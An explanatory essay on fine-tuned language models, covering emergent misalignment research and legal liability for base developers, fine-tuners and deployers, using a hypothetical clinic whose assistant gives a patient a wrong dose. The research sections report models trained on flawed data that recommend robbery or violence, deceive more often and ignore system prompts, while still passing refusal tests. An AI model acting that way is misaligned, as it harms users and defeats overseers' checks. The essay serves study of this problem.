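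A more useful question is whether someone can restore one behaviour while keeping the rest of B's work. C might want the model to follow system prompts as well as A's model did but still discuss doses, and deleting the adapter would undo both of B's changes.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the fine-tuner did not intend to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on several thousand coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

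The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the same eight questions, the rate was 7.5 per cent. A copy of GPT-4o that they trained on secure code gave such answers 0.2 per cent of the time, so the effect depended on the flaws in the code rather than on code training itself.

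They also ran broader tests on the original model and both copies. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthful answers | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing 240 neutral sentences without harmful content | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

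The last row is the most worrying for anyone who has to check a derived model. The copy trained on insecure code still refused nearly every harmful request, so a fine-tuner who tested only its refusals would have found almost nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as absent in that case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says only that the teaching context removed most of the effect, and adds that a later experiment on open-weight models still found some. Even so, an honest reason for the request made a striking difference, given that the code was equally bad.

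Other kinds of bad training data have similar effects. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of wrong advice made the model misbehave beyond the subject it covered, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

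Fine-tuning misaligns some models more easily than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two, both very large, became misaligned each time. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 did worse on their test. This is less surprising because some of the test questions were about people's safety.

Domingues and colleagues tried 13 sets of training data on eight open-weight models and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model went from misbehaving in 20 per cent of its answers to 60 per cent, the shift would be 40 out of a possible 80, or 0.5. The models' average shifts ranged from almost zero to 0.57.

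The two newest models changed least, which may be good news, though Domingues and colleagues suspect that the adapters couldn't reach much of the newest Qwen model's unusual internal design. Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of ability on average, so in most cases the training changed behavior far more than ability. Training on one dataset produced no harmful answers to the eight original questions, although deception rose by 0.31 on the fuller test.

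These experiments are evidence that B's model is new, since a small amount of training can change behaviour across many subjects, but not that B deserves to direct the result. Unlike a winemaker, who intends to make wine, a firm that trains a coding assistant doesn't intend it to recommend robbery.

### Where the bad behaviour comes from

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The ordinary model misbehaved when they strengthened this feature, and the retrained models misbehaved less when they weakened it.

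One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many sorts of people, including nasty ones. A nasty character would give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model nearly restored its normal behaviour. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that matched these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

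If this is right, A has a better argument that it made the main contribution, because B's training only brought out something that A's pretraining had already put there. A may be reluctant to make that argument if a patient has been injured, since it could also make A more responsible for the injury.

The explanation isn't settled. Domingues and colleagues describe two rivals, one based on the intentions that the training data implies and another on the training process itself. They point out that each theory rests on different models and data, so the theories are hard to test against each other. The teaching experiment fits the theory about intentions well, though a defender of the persona explanation could say that a helpful teacher is a different character from a careless or malicious programmer.

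Schreiber and Goldstein attribute much of the misalignment to training for too long. They saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and found that the model usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Stopping early never achieved this with reckless medical advice, because the model learned the skill and the bad behaviour together.

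### Whether more training can undo it

Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o further on secure code, and about 120 examples cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, cut them to 0.5 per cent. However, the model corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so it behaved well in conversation but had not returned to its original state.

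*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about such quick recoveries. Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within about 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They used only one model, so the result doesn't show that Wang and colleagues were wrong about GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to check whether an apparent cure depends on something as superficial as length.

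Rao and colleagues also produced the original effect with a single rank-1 adapter. For the grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that adapter would have 8,192 numbers, about 0.05 per cent of the total. A court that measured novelty by the share of numbers B supplied would miss some very large changes in behaviour.

Preventing the problem may be no easier than fixing it afterwards. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises the relevant internal features during fine-tuning. The method suppressed the misalignment at first, but the misalignment came back when training went on longer.

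### Whether earlier training survives

Most fine-tuners aren't training their models on bad advice. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on good answers to the same requests, and those models' behaviour hardly changed. So fine-tuning doesn't necessarily undo a base developer's safety training.

Results for published models are more mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public models with the versions that the base developers had trained to follow instructions safely. Eight small Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, but one of them was the raw pretrained model, which had never had that training. Excluding it reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. The group also included models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. One derived model scored about 6 points higher on safety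 than the version it was compared with, and a family of four Qwen models showed no average loss.

So A can't be sure whether its safety training survives in models that other people make. This is awkward for a base developer that wants to control those models only through the habits it trained into them.

It is harder to say whether instruction priority survives fine-tuning. The closest evidence is *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026), which gave three models rank-4 adapters trained on selfish versions of everyday moral rules. Each model then had to choose what to do in dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that a manager had hired an unqualified favourite, and explain its choice. With no special system prompt, the retrained Llama model gave self-interested reasons in 85 per cent of the answers that people checked, but it gave principled reasons every time when the system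 prompt stressed honesty and fairness.

Conversely, a system prompt that encouraged selfishness made the original Llama model give self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time, without any retraining. These percentages come from about 20 answers in each condition, and the Qwen model was less affected by the selfish training. Still, the results are encouraging for C because they suggest that a deployer's instructions can outweigh a fine-tuner's training.

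These experiments don't show that the model would obey C over a patient. No user asked for anything the system prompt had forbidden, and a model can take its tone from a system prompt and still give in when somebody argues with it.

### Tracing a model to its base

If B hides where its model came from, A may be unable to enforce its licence, and an injured patient may not find everyone who helped make the model. Cursor left references to Kimi where its users could find them, but a more careful company would have removed them.

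In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) tried to identify adapted image generators from their images alone. An auditor sends the same prompt to a suspect service many times, computes a statistical signature that reflects how many independent ways the images vary, and compares it with the signature of a known base model.

They tested the method on two kinds of false claim. A company might say it built its model independently when it had adapted someone else's. To catch this, the auditor must tell the base model and its adaptations apart from unrelated models. The method scored 0.855 on this task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company might also blame the base developer for illegal images that its own adaptation had produced. The auditor must then tell the untouched base model apart from everything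 else, and the method scored 1.000.

That result is impressive, but the test involved only five adaptations and five unrelated models, and Cheung and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the method. It would need considerable changes before anyone could use it on the clinic's assistant, because language models produce words instead of images. An investigator who has the weights can compare the files directly.

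Better tracing helps one developer prove that another used its model, but it doesn't prove that the first developer should control the result, any more than tracing the wood in Cooley's church organ would entitle the wood's owner to the organ. Tracing may help base developers more by clearing them of blame. If an auditor can show that a harmful service isn't running the original model, the company that adapted the model can't blame the firm that trained it.

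### What B changed in the clinic's model

B's model is new in the way that matters to a nurse with dosing questions, because it answers questions that A's model would have refused. It is probably still A's model on most other subjects, with slightly different behavior.

B also has to worry about changes it didn't intend. Suppose 3 per cent of its 100,000 dosing examples contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once a quarter of their health examples were wrong, so 3,000 errors probably wouldn't make the assistant misaligned, though it could still learn the wrong doses. But they also found that the toxic persona strengthened when only 5 per cent of the examples were wrong, well before the model misbehaved in their tests.

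B could test whether its retraining had made the model worse at following system prompts by running Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the two versions on a subject that A's model will discuss. The system prompt might restrict the clinic's rota to staff, and 500 simulated patients could then ask for it. If A's model revealed the rota 20 times and B's revealed it 70 times, B's retraining would have made the problem much worse, but A's model would already have had a weakness.

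## Whether the party that gives the orders must also bear the blame

Suppose Firm A's original model already ignored some system prompts, and Firm B's retraining made it ignore them more often. The patient can then blame both firms for the model's failure to obey Clinic C. She can also blame C, which relied on a written instruction and left her alone with the terminal. C was in command when the model gave her the wrong dose, but it is much less obvious that C should pay for all the harm.

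On one view, liability should follow control. Reed and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption behind regulation. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who think a party can be responsible only if it knows about a risk and can control it at the same time. The view seems fair to suppliers as well as victims. C chose to use the model, benefited from it and could have switched it off, while A had no say in what C did.

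But the party that gives an order doesn't always control what happens next. Reed and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent sets its goal, while the agent works out how to reach it. The law doesn't hold the person in charge responsible every time an employee disobeys or a machine breaks. Much depends on what that person could have foreseen and what precautions they took. If C gave a sensible order and couldn't have foreseen that the model would ignore it, a rule based on control may leave nobody to compensate the patient.

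On the other view, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply or is best able to pay for it, regardless of who gives the orders. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the classic case for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose A could correct a wrong figure in its model for $50,000, while 500 clinics would each have to spend $1,000 to catch the same error. Together the clinics would spend ten times as much as A, so A should be liable, which gives it a reason to fix the figure. C should be liable for harm from an unlocked terminal, because only C can lock it.

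The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that applies a strong form of the second view. A company that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derived model, while deployers would be exempt. One patient's wrong dose presumably wouldn't count as a catastrophe, but the same principle would make A liable for models it can neither see nor switch off.

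The best argument for such a rule is that A makes the one decision nobody can reverse, releasing the weights. But A might respond by releasing nothing, and clinics would lose the models that others could have built. The bill also exempts "integrators". If B counted as one, the new liability would give it no reason to test its retraining, although the bill leaves ordinary negligence claims in place.

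### Two chatbots in court

Courts have so far had to use older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered advice given by a chatbot on the airline's website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

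Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure the information on its website was accurate, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

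Nobody asked who had built the chatbot, and Moffatt didn't need to know. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't help much in choosing between the two views, because Air Canada both controlled the website and could most easily have compared the chatbot's answers with its own policy.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* separates them better, because the plaintiff also sued a supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company that ran the app, its founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google, and Garcia alleged that they had developed the underlying technology there and that Google later helped the company.

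In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the claims to continue. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The plaintiff sued Google as a component manufacturer. A component's supplier can be liable if it substantially helps build the component into somebody else's product and that integration makes the product defective. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. But a judge at this stage must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Judge Conway found them sufficient.

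The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had done what Garcia alleged. The ruling still shows that an American court may let a victim sue a supplier that gave the chatbot no instructions. A would be harder to sue on this ground than Google, because A published its weights and didn't help B retrain the model. If A's engineers had helped, the claim would look much more like Garcia's.

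### The new European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software in the law on defective products. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU set in a correction that May. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A court can also order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses.

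Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for "substantial", that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. For AI models, Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's definition.

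B can't avoid liability by arguing that it did too little retraining to count as a manufacturer, because the directive also treats anyone who develops a product, or puts their own name on one, as a manufacturer. If B became a manufacturer only by modifying A's model, it may have a defence, because a modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part that the modification didn't affect. That rule is hard to apply to a retrained model, in which B may have altered every weight, though it makes sense for a tractor with a new engine and old brakes.

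A's position depends on how the directive defines "control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else's modification. A's licence permits retraining, so a court could decide that B modified the model within A's control, even though A had never heard of B.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The permission that weakened A's claim to direct B's model could therefore make A liable for the model's defects.

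A would reply that a general licence isn't consent to any particular change. One of the directive's recitals gives A some support, since a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by leaving it technically possible to add one. But A went further by giving permission. Courts haven't yet had a chance to decide the point.

A could also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, if the wrong dose came from its pretraining. A would probably answer that its model, as released, refused to state any dose, and that the danger came from B's decision to remove the refusal. The directive supports this defence if A can attribute the defect to the design of the finished product. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect a hobbyist. A company can't qualify for this exemption just by charging nothing, because under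 the directive commercial supply may be free of charge.

Under the directive's rule on updates, a company that can supply updates may be liable for failing to provide one that safety requires. This brings the directive closer to the first view, though liability depends on the ability to repair the model rather than the right to instruct it. The rule clearly covers a developer that hosts its model, and it probably covers B too, because B can send C a corrected copy.

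### Claiming from several companies

When several companies are liable under the directive for the same injury, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. That company must then pursue the others.

For example, the patient loses €300,000, and a court holds A responsible for 20 per cent of it and B for 80 per cent. B has only €50,000 left. The patient can collect all €300,000 from A. A is entitled to €240,000 from B but gets €50,000, so it pays €250,000 for an injury that was mostly B's fault. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would get €60,000 from A and €50,000 from B, and would bear the other €190,000 herself.

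This is hard on A, but the alternative is harder on the patient, who had no way to check B's finances. A could at least have asked its licensees to carry insurance.

C's failure to lock the terminal doesn't reduce what A or B owes the patient, because under the directive a manufacturer can't subtract a third party's share of the fault. A court may reduce the award if the patient herself was at fault. The companies can agree on who will reimburse whom, but no contract can limit the patient's claim against a manufacturer.

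C is usually outside the directive, because using a product doesn't make someone its manufacturer. C might become a manufacturer by deliberately opening the assistant to patients, if that was a substantial modification. Otherwise the patient would have to sue C for negligence under national law. National law also covers most losses other than injury or damage to property or data. The directive would not have covered Moffatt's overpriced ticket, for example. Hacker and Holweg regret that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have covered some of these claims.

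Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025. Delay can matter a great deal to a victim, because a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Until her country legislates, she may have to rely on the old rules, which don't mention software.

### American rules and proposals

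California has a narrower law, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. The statute lists all three roles in the clinic case, but it gives the patient no new claim against any of them. A, B and C could each still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that one of the others caused it.

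The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would go much further by creating a federal right to sue over defective AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Congress has not passed it, and the senators will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

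The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. It defines "developer" to include anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and design includes fine-tuning. B would almost certainly qualify, and so would A if it persuaded a court that it owned B's model under the doctrine of accession.

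A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes the system's purpose, function or design. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. C's staff-only instruction therefore wouldn't make C liable as a developer, but ignoring B's stated purpose and offering doses to patients could.

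A developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But A authorised the retraining, so B's work wouldn't count as a substantial modification, and A would lose that protection. The European directive may produce the same result under different rules.

If C had neither modified nor misused the model, the court would have to dismiss C from the case as long as the developer was present and could pay, even though C was giving the orders. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, C would have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. C could then seek reimbursement from the developer, although a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little.

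The bill has no specific provision for deployers who are merely careless, such as a clinic that leaves a terminal unlocked. An injured patient would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. The bill's rule on shared fault is also confusing, because it makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that each caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each party is liable for the whole. With the shares in the earlier example, the difference could cost a victim €190,000.

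The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, and there was a discussion draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The patient is a third party, since she had no contract with A or B. But for a derived model, the clarity of such a rule depends on how clearly it defines the developer.

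The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A Senate discussion draft from March would instead give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

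Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025 and not passed, would instead shield developers from liability if they disclose how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The text on congress.wiki applies the shield to errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses the AI to provide professional services, presumably because a professional such as a doctor can judge the answer before acting on it. If a nurse counted as a learned professional and had asked for the dose, B might have been immune. The patient asked for it herself, so the shield probably wouldn't apply. B's liability would then depend on who asked the question, which C could control but B couldn't.

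### Who might pay the clinic's patient

The table assumes that the European directive applies to B's assistant, and that the AI LEAD Act passes as introduced.

| Party | Ground in Europe | Ground in the United States | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, base developer | Made a defective component, or consented to the modification that caused the defect | Developer under the AI LEAD Act; component supplier if it helped B build the assistant | Its model refused to give doses until B retrained it |
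| B, fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the assistant | Developer under the AI LEAD Act, because it fine-tuned the model | The error was in something it didn't change |
| C, deployer | Negligence under national law | Negligence under state law; stand-in under the AI LEAD Act if the developer can't pay | It reasonably relied on B and told the model to serve staff only |

B is the easiest target in both places because it sold the assistant as fit for dosing, the task at which the assistant failed. C's defence is weaker than it looks because of what C knew about the terminal. A's liability is the hardest to predict, but the patient's lawyers would probably sue A anyway because it may have the most money.

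### Whether liability brings a right to direct

None of these rules gives a company the right to direct a model just because it might be liable for the harm the model causes. Similarly, a brake manufacturer must pay if its brakes fail, but it can't tell the car's owner where to drive. The AI LEAD Act would let a judge order a company to change its conduct, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release, but both powers would belong to the state.

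Liability gives a company a reason to seek control through its licence. If A may have to pay for harm at any clinic that uses a descendant of its model, it will want to ban medical use. Such a ban could help A in court even if A never enforced it, because A could deny that it had consented to B's retraining. But if A knew that fine-tuners routinely ignored the ban, a court applying the AI LEAD Act might still find that A had reasonably anticipated the retraining.

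Handing over authority also does not remove liability. B and C might agree that C decides whether the model asks about a patient's kidneys in an emergency. If C turns the question off and the model then gives a dangerous dose, the patient can still sue B in Europe as the manufacturer, whatever the contract says. B would be wise to make C promise to reimburse it and to check that C is insured.
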